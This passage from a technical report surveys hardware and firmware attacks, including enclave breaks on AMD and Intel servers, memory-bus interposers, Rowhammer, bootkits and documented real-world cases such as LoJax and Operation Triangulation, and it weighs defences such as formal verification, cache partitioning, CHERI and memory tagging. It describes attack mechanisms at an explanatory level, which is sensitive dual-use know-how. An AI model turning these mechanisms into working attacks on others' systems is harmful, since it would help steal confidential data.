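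Staleus, from the same research group, exploited an inconsistency between main memory and the processor's caches. When the main processor changes data, the new value may stay in a cache before it reaches memory, so other components normally check the caches first to get the latest value. According to XCA's *Staleus* (2026), on the group's website, a malicious hypervisor could make the security processor skip this check and use outdated data. The group could then again turn on debug mode and read or change a virtual machine's memory.

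Staleus required only control of the hypervisor, and it worked every time on the two servers tested, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5. AMD accepted that the attack was within its threat model and issued an advisory, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*. In May 2026, AMD disclosed two more flaws caused by missing locks on settings. It rated one 8.5 for severity because an attacker might be able to run code on the security processor. Server makers were to distribute the fixes in firmware updates.

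### Hosts that control the startup

Two attacks published in November 2026, Mior and Skyfall, relied on the host's control over how protected virtual machines start (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026).

Mior, also from ETH Zurich, made the security processor write part of the ownership table to a graphics card instead of main memory. The researchers believe that the security processor reads its entries back to check them. Discarded writes would fail such a check, but the card could store the entries and return them, so startup appeared normal while part of the real table remained uninitialized.

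XCA's *Mior* (2026) classes its attack as software-only. Like Fabricked, Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, but it also needs a suitable device attached to the server. The team ran the attack on a Zen 5 server and could then read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. The debug attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable.

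Mior is a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked did not prevent. AMD lists new security-processor firmware for Mior, dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December.

Skyfall reads secrets left in a cache. A hypervisor can deliberately make a virtual machine fail to start after the processor has cached part of the machine's saved state, and the processor then does not clean up as it normally would. AMD processors use a short hash of an address to find its data in the cache quickly. *SKYFALL* explains that two different addresses can have the same hash, so a read of the attacker's own memory may briefly use the victim's data during speculative execution.

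The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine that they had modified to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They did not demonstrate the whole attack on an unmodified machine, but they said a real attacker could use an existing technique to stop the machine at the right moment. Skyfall also exposed decrypted microcode and the memory that firmware uses in system management mode.

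Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor. It exploits gaps in the fixes for a group of flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025. AMD lists new microcode, also dated August 12, and planned to send platform firmware to server makers in November.

### Why encrypted memory reveals repeated values

Data travels between the processor and the memory chips over a set of wires called the memory bus. Someone who opens a server can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket. The board can record or interfere with all the data that passes through it. If the data is encrypted strongly enough, a recording should reveal nothing about its contents.

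Current server processors from Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption. For a key *K*, an address *a* and a block of data *m*, the encrypted block is

*C* = *E*_K(*a*, *m*).

The encryption depends on the address, so the same data looks different in different places. But if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted blocks are identical. Suppose a program writes four secret values in turn to one address, and each is either 0 or 1. An observer records the encrypted blocks A, B, A, A. The secret must be 0100 or 1011, so the observer has narrowed 16 possibilities to 2 without decrypting anything. Learning any one of the four values reveals the other three.

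A processor could prevent this by including a counter *n* that changes with every write:

*C* = *E*_K(*a*, *n*, *m*).

Repeated data would then look different each time. If the processor also verified the counter when reading, it could detect an outdated copy. But storing the counters takes a lot of memory. A simple scheme with an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte line would need an extra eighth of a terabyte for each terabyte of memory, and the counters would need protection too. More compact schemes exist, but the extra work still slows memory access.

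Constant-time programming does not solve this problem, because the program still has to write its data to memory.

### Four attacks on the memory bus

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone observing the memory bus could learn information from the addresses, which SGX left unencrypted. Earlier work put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues, but newer attacks cost far less.

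| Attack | Published | Memory | What the interposer does | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | Under €50 |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts |

The WireTap figure is the top of the range that Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives for WireTap and Battering RAM together. All four attacks require both physical access to the inside of the server and privileged software on it.

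Battering RAM makes two different addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach encrypted data that the processor is supposed to protect. The same researchers had used a similar trick in a 2024 attack called BadRAM, which Intel and AMD countered with checks at startup. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during those checks and changes the addresses later. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, said the attack left no trace and could not be fixed easily because the weakness was in the hardware.

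WireTap and TEE.fail exploited deterministic encryption by building a dictionary that matched encrypted blocks to known values, then using it to interpret later traffic. In one test of TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a SEV-SNP virtual machine, even though the library's signing code was constant-time. AMD's ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, was also on, but it does not hide what passes along the wires.

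*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits encrypted memory's lack of protection against outdated data. The researchers compare this memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, in which an old line still looks valid if someone stops the owner from adding a new one. Their attack uses an interposer that drops chosen writes without alerting the processor.

On TDX, DDRop could turn on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine and forge an attestation report for a malicious one. A stronger TDX setting that detects altered data would have prevented the debug-mode attack but not the forgery. Installing the interposer takes minutes, and afterward the attacker can work entirely through software.

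Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode could not change how current processors encrypt memory. Programs could add changing values to their data before the processor encrypts it, but The Hacker News reported that this was likely to be expensive. Neither Intel nor AMD has announced a fix for the weakness that TEE.fail exploits.

### What one stolen attestation key can do

If an attacker reads the hospital's virtual machine, the damage is mostly confined to the hospital's data, but an attacker who steals the right attestation key can deceive customers who have never used the compromised machine.

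On Intel servers, SGX and TDX attestation reports depend on a chain of signatures. Intel certifies a key for each machine, and an Intel enclave uses that key to approve a second key, which signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the machine's key from a server that Intel's system rated fully up to date, after observing a single signing operation. They could then approve their own signing keys and produce reports describing any software they liked.

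With the stolen key, an attacker can run ordinary, unprotected software on any computer and send customers a forged report that the software is running securely in an enclave. The report's signature and measurement both pass the hospital's checks, so the hospital hands over its own key. Intel could revoke the stolen key if it learned of the theft, but a forged report contains no sign of it.

The false report also undermined Nvidia's attestation. A customer who uses an Nvidia graphics processor for confidential work normally checks two reports, one for the virtual machine on the main processor and one for the graphics processor. The virtual machine's software is supposed to confirm that the graphics processor belongs to the same system. Chuang and colleagues could replace that software because they could forge the first report. They then presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer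 as their own.

The team demonstrated this on two applications, including a chat interface for a language model. Both were built with dstack, a tool for running software in TDX virtual machines, and both passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran with no enclave protection. The researchers did not have to break Nvidia's chip, because the attestation scheme relied on the protected virtual machine, as Gu and colleagues had noted.

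Breaking one enclave can also compromise a whole system if many enclaves share a secret. The blockchain network Secret, designed for private transactions, stored the same master key in an enclave on every machine that validated transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that one machine used to receive the master key. This gave them the master key and access to confidential data across the whole network, without a forged attestation report.

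### Should enclaves withstand physical attacks?

The chip makers did not dispute that these attacks work. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". It had responded similarly to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that its threat model excluded such attacks.

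Schneier disagreed, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a reader of the post, replied that enclaves are mainly useful for protecting against malicious software on the same machine and proving which code is running. Stubbs wrote that protecting a whole system from physical attack would require the kind of tamper-resistant equipment used to store valuable cryptographic keys.

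The vendors' position is consistent with their published threat models. It also fits a large cloud company that guards its buildings well, where a remote attacker might take over a hypervisor, or a dishonest administrator might misuse it, without getting near the server's memory modules. An enclave that resists only software attacks still protects customers from both.

Sellers often promise more than that. Cyberus Technology, a company that works on confidential computing, says TDX and SEV-SNP ensure that not even the cloud operator can reach a customer's data. Since the operator owns the building and employs the technicians, a customer who takes the promise literally would expect it to cover someone opening the server. A talk announced by TU Graz, *Past the Perimeter* (2026), also listed protection from eavesdropping on the memory bus among the promises of confidential computing.

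Some customers use enclaves on machines that nobody physically guards for them. In certain blockchain networks, anyone can connect a machine from anywhere if it presents a valid attestation report. BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, used TDX so that participants would not have to trust the machines' operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions early. In these networks, the enclave is supposed to restrain the operator, who has physical access to the machine, so its security guarantees need to cover physical attacks.

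The exclusion leaves some risk even in a guarded data center. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access. Their interposer requires only one brief visit, so guards and cameras would have to prevent every such visit, even by people with legitimate reasons to be there.

AMD has fixed at least one flaw outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that required physical access and could let someone run code on the security processor. The company said the attack was out of scope but released firmware fixes, the first dated December 2, 2025. Firmware could not have fixed deterministic encryption, which suggests that AMD's decision to repair a flaw depends on how practical the fix is as well as on the formal scope.

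Since TEE.fail, some blockchain projects have started to check that a machine is in a known cloud data center, or to accept only particular processors in secure locations. Chuang and colleagues consider the second option stricter. Either measure would stop an anonymous operator from using an interposer at home, but customers would again have to trust the company that runs the data center.

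## Which of these attacks have been used on real victims?

Attackers have used malicious firmware, altered boot software, hypervisor escapes and a hidden hardware feature against real victims. There is no confirmed public case of a Rowhammer attack on a real victim. It is unclear whether anyone has used Spectre-type attacks or memory-bus attacks on enclaves outside research.

Researchers mostly tested those attacks on machines they owned or rented, but a few tests went further. The Hacker News reported that in 2026, researchers read host memory on the live services of DigitalOcean and Vercel. Those flaws evidently worked outside a laboratory, but this does not show that criminals had exploited them.

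### LoJax

ESET's *LoJax* (2018) described what the company believed was the first UEFI rootkit found on a victim's machine. The name comes from LoJack, an anti-theft program that many laptop makers build into their firmware so that it survives if a thief reinstalls Windows. By early 2017 at the latest, intruders had altered an old copy of the program to contact their own servers, changing only a few tens of bytes.

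ESET then found tools for adding a malicious module to a computer's firmware, and confirmed that the intruders had succeeded on at least one machine. The module put LoJax back even if the owner reinstalled Windows or replaced the hard drive. The intruders could install it only where the firmware chip's write protection was flawed or badly configured.

LoJax's targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. ESET attributed LoJax with high confidence to Sednit, a hacking group also known as APT28 and Fancy Bear, because it shared servers with the group's earlier malware and appeared alongside the group's other tools. ESET does not link such groups to countries. The US Department of Justice had blamed the same group for hacking the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election.

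### BlackLotus and HybridPetya

The BlackLotus bootkit was on sale in criminal forums for $5,000 by October 2022. Late that year, ESET noticed one of the bootkit's components in the reports that its security products send back. WeLiveSecurity (2023), ESET's research blog, published the first public analysis in March 2023.

BlackLotus worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines with Secure Boot on. It brought its own copies of old Windows boot programs that Secure Boot still accepted. Its installer needed administrator rights and turned off memory integrity and disk encryption before restarting the machine.

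Less is known about the victims of BlackLotus than about those of LoJax. ESET could not tell how the bootkit reached them, and thought few attackers were using it because so few samples had turned up. Some installers stopped if the computer's regional settings were for Russia, Ukraine or certain nearby countries. A demonstration of the flaw it exploits had been public since August 2022, and the developer had probably just adapted that.

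HybridPetya is ransomware that can also install itself beneath Windows. ESET found samples that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, in February 2025. One version could bypass Secure Boot on outdated machines. ESET saw no sign of attacks in its telemetry, and nobody appears to have reported a victim since.

### VMware escapes

In March 2025, Broadcom fixed three flaws in its VMware products that Microsoft had discovered. Together, the flaws let someone with administrator rights in a virtual machine take over the host. Security Affairs reported that Broadcom had information suggesting that attackers were already exploiting them. According to SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure*, the company gave no details of the attacks.

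Huntress' *The Great VM Escape* describes an intrusion that the security company observed in December 2025. The attackers probably entered through a compromised VPN, which provides remote access to an organization's network. They used a hijacked administrator account to reach the server that managed the organization's logins, where they deployed a toolkit for escaping from VMware virtual machines.

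The toolkit covered 155 builds of VMware's hypervisor. One component was dated November 2023, 16 months before Broadcom's fixes. Huntress had "moderate confidence" that the toolkit used the same three flaws. Huntress stopped the intrusion, which it thought could have ended in a ransomware attack. It is unclear whether the escape succeeded.

Some of the toolkit's folder names were in simplified Chinese, and Huntress concluded that its developer probably worked in a Chinese-speaking region. SecurityWeek went further and attributed the toolkit to "a Chinese threat actor". The language is a clue to who wrote the toolkit, but someone else may have used it. Security Affairs' *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware attacks* later reported that ransomware groups were using one of the three flaws.

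### Operation Triangulation

In mid-2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky revealed that spyware had infected the iPhones of dozens of its senior employees, according to SecurityWeek. The spyware arrived in an iMessage, and the victim did not have to tap anything. According to The Record's *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says*, the campaign had been active since 2019 and exploited four flaws that Apple had not yet fixed.

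That December, Kaspersky (2023) announced that the attackers had used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips to bypass a hardware-based memory protection. The attack worked on iPhones running iOS versions up to 16.6. Kaspersky suggested that the feature may have relied on "security through obscurity", meaning that only secrecy protected it. According to BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature*, nobody knew how the attackers had learned about the feature.

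The Russian government accused the United States of hacking thousands of phones to spy on diplomats. BGR reported that Russian officials offered no evidence, and Apple denied the claims. Kaspersky's Boris Larin said the company could not conclusively attribute the attack to any known group.

Of the confirmed cases, this one most resembles the laboratory attacks on hardware. Fiedler and colleagues had warned that a proof about a chip is only as reliable as the chip's manual, and this chip had a feature that its public documentation left out. But the attackers used a function built into the chip, which is more reliable than a timing leak or an electrical fault.

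In March 2026, Kaspersky (2026) found an updated version of one of Triangulation's exploits in Coruna, a kit that targets 23 flaws in iOS. The company was confident that the same author had written the kernel exploits in both. Two of Coruna's other kernel exploits were written after Kaspersky had exposed Triangulation.

### How many computers could Rowhammer affect?

In a Russian news report from late October, *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, Antipov (2026) stated that there had been no real Rowhammer incidents. AMD had nevertheless slowed down DDR5 memory as a precaution. *Rowhammer Attacks*, an undated guide from the security company G5 Cyber Security, claims that people have observed such attacks outside research, though rarely. No documented incident has been publicly established to support that claim.

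Laboratory tests can exaggerate the danger because researchers choose the hardware and tune their tools to it. For *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested ordinary people's computers. They put automated Rowhammer tests online and handed out thousands of USB drives. Between December 2024 and June 2025, volunteers sent back 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers.

The tests flipped bits on 93 of the computers, or 11.3%. Earlier studies had found bit flips in 18% to 100% of the laptops or memory modules they tested. Most of the software's tools needed to know how memory addresses corresponded to rows in the chips, but on more than half of the computers the software could not work this out.

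The true share of vulnerable computers is probably higher. Longer tests found bit flips more often, in 10.6% of eight-hour results compared with 4.7% of three-hour results. The team also had no time to add the one tool that worked well on AMD machines. None of the 83 results from DDR5 machines showed flips, but that tool was also the only one then known to flip bits in DDR5.

Heckel and colleagues considered the overall rate high enough to make Rowhammer practical for attackers, but that depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who can try 1,000 computers and doesn't need any particular one might find more than 100 with bit flips, but the odds of success on one chosen server are poor. Flipping a bit is also only the first step in an attack. The tests relied on a memory setting that ordinary programs usually can't turn on, and the team said that turning its software into a real attack would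 take "serious engineering effort".

### Comparing the attacks

The table shows the usual requirements for each kind of attack. Individual attacks vary.

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Can software repair it? | Confirmed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware implant | Administrator rights and a poorly protected firmware chip | Control that survives a new disk | Usually, with clean firmware and correct settings | Yes: LoJax |
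| Bootkit | Administrator rights or physical access | Control before the kernel starts | Yes, but old signed programs need revoking | Yes: BlackLotus |
| Hypervisor escape | Control of a guest | Control of the host and its other guests | Yes | Yes: VMware flaws |
| Hidden hardware feature | Other flaws that first give access to the device | A way past a memory protection | Yes, in the iPhone case | Yes: Triangulation |
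| Spectre-type attack | Usually a program or guest on the same machine | Secret data, often slowly | Partly, at some cost in speed | Unclear |
| Rowhammer | A program or guest on the same machine | Altered data, sometimes full control | Partly | None confirmed |
| Software attack on an enclave | Usually control of the host | Protected data, sometimes false attestation | Often, with new microcode or firmware | Unclear |
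| Memory-bus attack on an enclave | Control of the host and brief physical access | Protected data or false attestation | No general repair for current processors | Unclear |

Refreshing memory more often stops some Rowhammer attacks, but owners cannot update the memory chips they already have. Because of this, the researchers who developed the Phoenix attack told The Hacker News (2025), existing memory "will remain vulnerable for many years".

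### Why the lack of known victims is weak evidence

A Spectre-type attack leaves its traces in the processor's caches and predictors, where other programs soon overwrite them. Ordinary security logs record events such as logins and network connections, not the processor's wrong guesses. Even Cloudflare, which monitors for such attacks, could have missed some, since researchers evaded its detection.

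Rowhammer can leave more evidence, including crashes and memory errors. A failing chip causes these too, so an administrator might replace the memory without suspecting an attack.

Memory-bus attacks can be even harder to notice. Earlier devices for DDR5 slowed the bus, which might have alerted someone, but De Meulemeester and colleagues built one that runs at full speed. After reading a protected virtual machine's data, their attack restores the original encrypted contents, and the machine keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

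Investigators discovered several of the confirmed attacks through their more conventional parts. ESET traced LoJax through an altered Windows program and known servers, and found BlackLotus through a component that downloaded other malware. Huntress found the VMware toolkit during a network intrusion. The toolkit removed some of its traces and communicated with the host through a channel that network monitoring can't detect. If someone stole a password with a Spectre-type attack and then logged in normally, investigators would see a valid login and might blame a phishing email.

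A simple calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. If each attack independently has a probability *q* of becoming public, the chance that *n* attacks all stay secret is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 10%, the chance that 50 attacks would all stay secret is only about 0.5%, but if *q* is 1%, that chance is about 60%. Nobody knows the real value of *q*, and it probably differs between criminals who attack thousands of people and a spy agency with a handful of targets. The lack of public reports is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread use, but weak evidence against rare, targeted attacks.

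### Cheaper routes or unseen attacks?

The confirmed cases support the explanation that attackers usually have easier options. Huntress stressed that the intruders had entered through a VPN, even though their VMware toolkit was sophisticated. ESET was confident that Sednit used LoJax rarely compared with its other malware. The developer of BlackLotus had a public demonstration to work from. An attacker who can exploit an ordinary kernel flaw has little reason to spend days looking for a useful bit flip or to read memory at a few bytes per second.

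Attacks can also go unseen for a long time. Triangulation had been running for about four years when Kaspersky exposed it. Before LoJax, ESET knew of two other firmware implants, one from leaked files of the surveillance company Hacking Team and one from the Vault 7 leak. Neither had a publicly documented victim. Their developers may never have used them, or may have done so undetected.

Delay alone is a less convincing explanation for Spectre and Rowhammer. Researchers published Spectre almost nine years ago, and showed more than eleven years ago that Rowhammer could give a program control of a computer. If criminals had adopted either on a large scale, someone would probably have caught them by now. More likely, most attackers use easier methods, though a few well-funded groups could still be using Spectre or Rowhammer in secret.

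However, attackers do not always have an easier route. Triangulation's developers used a hardware feature to bypass a memory protection that blocked them, and they had the resources to do so. Operators in some blockchain networks may have a similar incentive to attack the enclaves in their own machines.

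## What can defenders do when the layer beneath cannot be trusted?

Most of the repairs described so far stop one kind of attack, and researchers often found a way around them within a few years. Defenders also have broader strategies that don't require knowing the next attack. Each strategy still relies on something lower down, but they rely on different things, so defenders can combine them.

| Strategy | What it relies on | Main cost | What it leaves open |
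|---|---|---|---|
| Prove critical code correct | Hardware that behaves like the model used in the proof | Expert work, increasingly shared with AI | Anything the model omits |
| Share less hardware | Knowing what programs share, and being able to divide or clear it | Some speed and unused capacity | Attacks by whoever runs the machine |
| Check memory accesses more finely | The new checks in the processor | New chips and changes to software | Leaks during speculation, and harmful actions that the rules allow |
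| Recover afterward | Noticing the attack, and a trustworthy way to install repairs | Update systems and downtime | Secrets already stolen, and faults in the chip itself |

### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only a few basic jobs, such as managing memory and passing messages. It leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. Its developers went beyond the complete analysis that Anderson asked for and proved that the code meets its specification, using a program called a proof assistant to check every step.

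In 2009, the seL4 project proved that its kernel's C code behaves exactly as specified. Later proofs show that, in certain configurations, one program cannot change or learn another's data without permission. For some processors, the project also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users of those versions don't have to trust the compiler. Thompson had shown that a compiler could insert a hidden password into a program it compiled.

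According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code it covered. Designing, writing, documenting and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including research on new tools.

The seL4 project reports that, in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. But developers found small defects in every kind of code the proofs left out, including the code that starts the kernel. They also found defects in unverified versions of seL4, such as those that run on several processor cores or use Intel's virtualization features.

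seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions for the results to hold. The hardware must behave like the model, the startup code and a few hundred lines of assembly code must be correct, and devices with direct memory access must not overwrite the kernel. The main theorem therefore has the form

(hardware matches the model) **and** (the kernel starts correctly) → (the kernel meets its specification).

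Rowhammer makes the first condition false, so the theorem guarantees nothing on a machine where an attacker can flip bits. Timing attacks can succeed even on hardware that matches the model, because the proof of confidentiality covers only the channels in the model, and the model leaves out timing. The proof of integrity doesn't need this restriction, so a timing leak alone doesn't undermine it.

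### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon applied the same approach to a commercial cloud. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes a small component that sits beneath Amazon's existing hypervisor and controls the page tables that confine each virtual machine. The component's models and proofs then came to about 260,000 lines. According to InfoQ (2026), it became generally available in June 2026 on Amazon's Graviton5 servers, which were the first in a major public cloud to have formally verified isolation between virtual machines.

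The rest of the hypervisor can access a guest's memory, registers or devices only through this component, so a flaw elsewhere should not expose customers' data. This is more practical than verifying a whole hypervisor, and it addresses the kind of page-table error that caused Januscape.

The confidentiality proof shows that a guest's private data doesn't affect what others can observe, apart from information the guest may release. Mulligan wrote that the correctness proofs covered all the component's operations, but at the release Saidi said in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the verification covered the requests for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, and that Amazon would extend it to other major parts. The proofs also assume that the hardware and the compiler are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, but until they do, customers rely on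 Amazon's description of what it proved.

### Proofs written with AI

Verification may soon take much less effort. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to help verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each of the 6,657 lines of kernel code.

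The comparison with seL4's 25 person-years is not exact, since xv6 already existed and the later team could build on earlier research. But the xv6 proof covers some things the original seL4 proof did not, including startup code, assembly code and several cores running at once. It also applies directly to the compiled kernel, so the proofs need repair after each recompilation, which changes the machine code throughout. An agent could make these repairs within several hours each time.

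People still had to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the work in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. A proof assistant checked the proofs, so they did not have to read them, but a valid proof can still establish something useless. Late in the project, they learned that their theorem about surviving a crash was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had noted this in a long design document they had not fully read.

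The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V processor model that the proof relied on. In the faulty model, one core could restore a page-table entry that another had just deleted. The researchers found this mistake because they could not complete a proof about page tables, but a proof won't expose every error in the model it relies on. Their theorems also don't rule out data leaks between processes.

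*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes another system, which combined a language model with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. People had already stated those theorems, so the result measures only part of the work of verifying a new kernel.

Researchers are also extending proofs down into the processor. *Granite* (2026) presents a way to prove that a processor design follows a contract stating which events may affect timing. Programmers could then write constant-time code knowing what can affect the chip's timing. The proof would fail if a prefetcher leaked more than the contract allowed. But such a proof covers only the design's logic, so it would not rule out physical faults like Rowhammer.

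### Least common mechanism

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, least common mechanism, advises designers to minimize the mechanisms that several users share and all users depend on. They reasoned that a shared mechanism may carry information between users, and that it has to be secure enough to satisfy the most demanding user.

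Later attacks showed that caches and branch predictors fit the first reason. If the attacker and the victim share neither, the attacker cannot learn anything by measuring how the victim changed them. This holds even for undiscovered attacks, but it is hard to find everything that two programs share.

### Dividing and clearing a processor

A kernel can reduce how much hardware programs share while they run on the same processor. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) proposed that operating systems should stop one program's activity from affecting another's speed, just as page tables stop it from changing another's memory. The kernel divides some hardware between programs and clears the rest whenever it switches from one to another.

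It can divide large caches by choosing each program's memory carefully. A frame's physical address partly determines where its data can go in the cache, so frames fall into groups, called colors, that never compete for the same space. For a cache of size *S*, pages of size *P*, and *w* possible places for each line, the number of colors is

*S* / (*w* × *P*).

For example, with 4-kilobyte pages, a 256-kilobyte cache that has eight places for each line has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colors. The kernel could give four colors to each of two programs. Ge and colleagues repeated a cache attack on GnuPG from another core. After they divided the cache this way, the spy program could no longer detect the victim.

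Small caches and branch predictors usually can't be divided like this, so the kernel has to clear them. The time this takes can leak information, because a cache takes longer to clear if the previous program changed more of the data in it. On one Arm chip, a program could use this delay to send about 1.4 bits each time the kernel switched programs. The kernel therefore always waits as long as the slowest possible clearing would take. It also gives each program or group of programs its own copy of the kernel, and blocks one group's interrupts while another is running.

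Ge and colleagues added these measures to seL4 and gave a set of test programs half the cache. The programs ran 3.4% slower on average on an Intel processor and 1.1% slower on an Arm one, though the worst slowdown was about 11%. One leak remained on the Intel chip because the kernel could not clear the prefetcher without slowing the system too much. The kernel also could not divide the connections that carry data between cores and memory, so two programs working together on different cores could still signal each other.

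In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) tested whether a more complex processor could clear its internal state thoroughly. Such processors keep an internal table of where each register's value currently is. An attacker might learn something from that table, but erasing it would also lose the program's data. To avoid that loss, they copied the registers to memory, cleared the core and then loaded the registers back. They added one instruction to an openly published commercial processor design and ran the modified design on a programmable chip. The change closed the three leaks they measured and slowed programs by 1.0% on average.

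Mainstream chips don't yet offer everything this approach needs. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026) that the Intel and Arm chips in the earlier tests had no way to clear many of their internal components. A RISC-V research platform now has the missing features, and Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 can use them to prevent timing leaks.

### Separate cores, machines and buildings

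A cloud company can avoid most clearing of processor state by giving each customer separate cores. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that most of Amazon's virtual machines keep their own cores for as long as they run. Cheaper "burstable" machines may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears the core's state between turns. Amazon also runs the software that provides disks and networking on hardware separate from the processors that customers use.

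Giving customers separate cores protects the caches and predictors inside those cores, but not everything outside them. Some of Amazon's virtual machines can still use the same parts of the largest cache at different times. Customers may also have data in the same memory chips, so separate cores alone don't prevent Rowhammer. A guest still shares its core with the hypervisor beneath it.

For customers who want more separation, Amazon rents whole machines to one customer at a time. This is close to what Ristenpart and colleagues proposed in 2009. It prevents attacks by other customers on the same machine, but a customer who needs only 8 cores of a 64-core machine also pays for the 56 left idle. The customer must also trust Amazon to remove anything the previous customer left in the firmware.

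The most complete form of separation is to keep a machine in a guarded room with no connection to other networks, often called an air gap. A remote attacker then has no direct way to reach the machine or get stolen secrets out of it. But most useful machines need new data and software, and someone has to carry these in. A technician's drive could bring in malicious firmware as easily as a security update. Separation also doesn't help if the machine was compromised before it arrived.

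A one-way link is less restrictive, since it could let a sensitive machine receive data but send nothing, or the reverse. Any link in the other direction, including one for error messages or remote maintenance, again raises Lampson's question of what else it could carry.

### Limits on every pointer

Page tables are a coarse form of protection. A program that can read one byte of a page can usually read all 4,096, so a page table won't stop it from reading past the end of a 100-byte message into the data next to it on the same page. Many attacks begin with errors like this.

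CHERI, a design developed at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, makes the processor enforce narrower limits on memory access than page tables do. A program normally refers to data with a pointer, which is just an address. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which also record the range of addresses the program may use and what it may do there. If a capability covers addresses 5,000 to 5,099, the processor refuses a read at 5,100, even when the page table would allow it.

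A program can make a narrower capability from one it already has, but not a wider one. The processor keeps a hidden bit with each capability to show that it is genuine. If the program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears this bit, and the program can no longer use the result to reach memory. These rules also make it easier to confine one part of a program, such as code that opens files from strangers, to the data it needs.

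Capabilities on a 64-bit machine take twice as much memory as ordinary pointers. Developers must recompile their software and sometimes rewrite parts of it, and owners need new processors. CHERI also still depends on the hardware. If a processor checked a capability's limits too late during speculation, it could repeat the flaw that Meltdown exploited, with a different kind of permission. A Rowhammer flip could also alter a stored capability without clearing its hidden bit, as an ordinary write would.

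### Memory tagging

Memory tagging, which Arm has added to its processor designs, is a check with lower overhead. Each 16-byte block of memory has a 4-bit tag, and each pointer carries a tag in some of its unused bits. The processor can reject an access if the two tags don't match. To help catch use-after-free errors, the system can change a block's tag when a program releases the memory, so an access through an old pointer will probably fail.

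If the system chooses at random from the 16 possible tags, an attacker using the wrong pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of a match. The chance that two independent guesses both succeed is 1 in 256. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, which makes repeated guessing difficult and may alert someone.

Speculative execution weakened this protection. Researchers found instruction sequences that let an attacker test a tag during work that the processor later discards. A wrong guess causes no crash, and the traces left in the cache differ depending on whether the tag matches. The attack revealed a tag in less than four seconds, with a success rate above 95%, and the researchers showed it could bypass tagging defenses in Google Chrome and the Linux kernel.

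An attacker who learns the tag still needs a memory error to exploit. Tagging also remains good at catching accidental errors, including those that developers can fix before an attacker finds them. But the assumption that a determined attacker will fail 15 times out of 16 depends on the tags staying secret.

### Keys, updates and fixed silicon

Prevention sometimes fails, so defenders also need ways to limit and repair the damage. Replacing keys on a schedule shortens the time a thief can use a stolen one, though it does not recover data the thief has already read. If a thief steals a key at a random moment between replacements, it remains useful for half the replacement interval on average, which is six months for a key replaced every year and 12 hours for one replaced every day.

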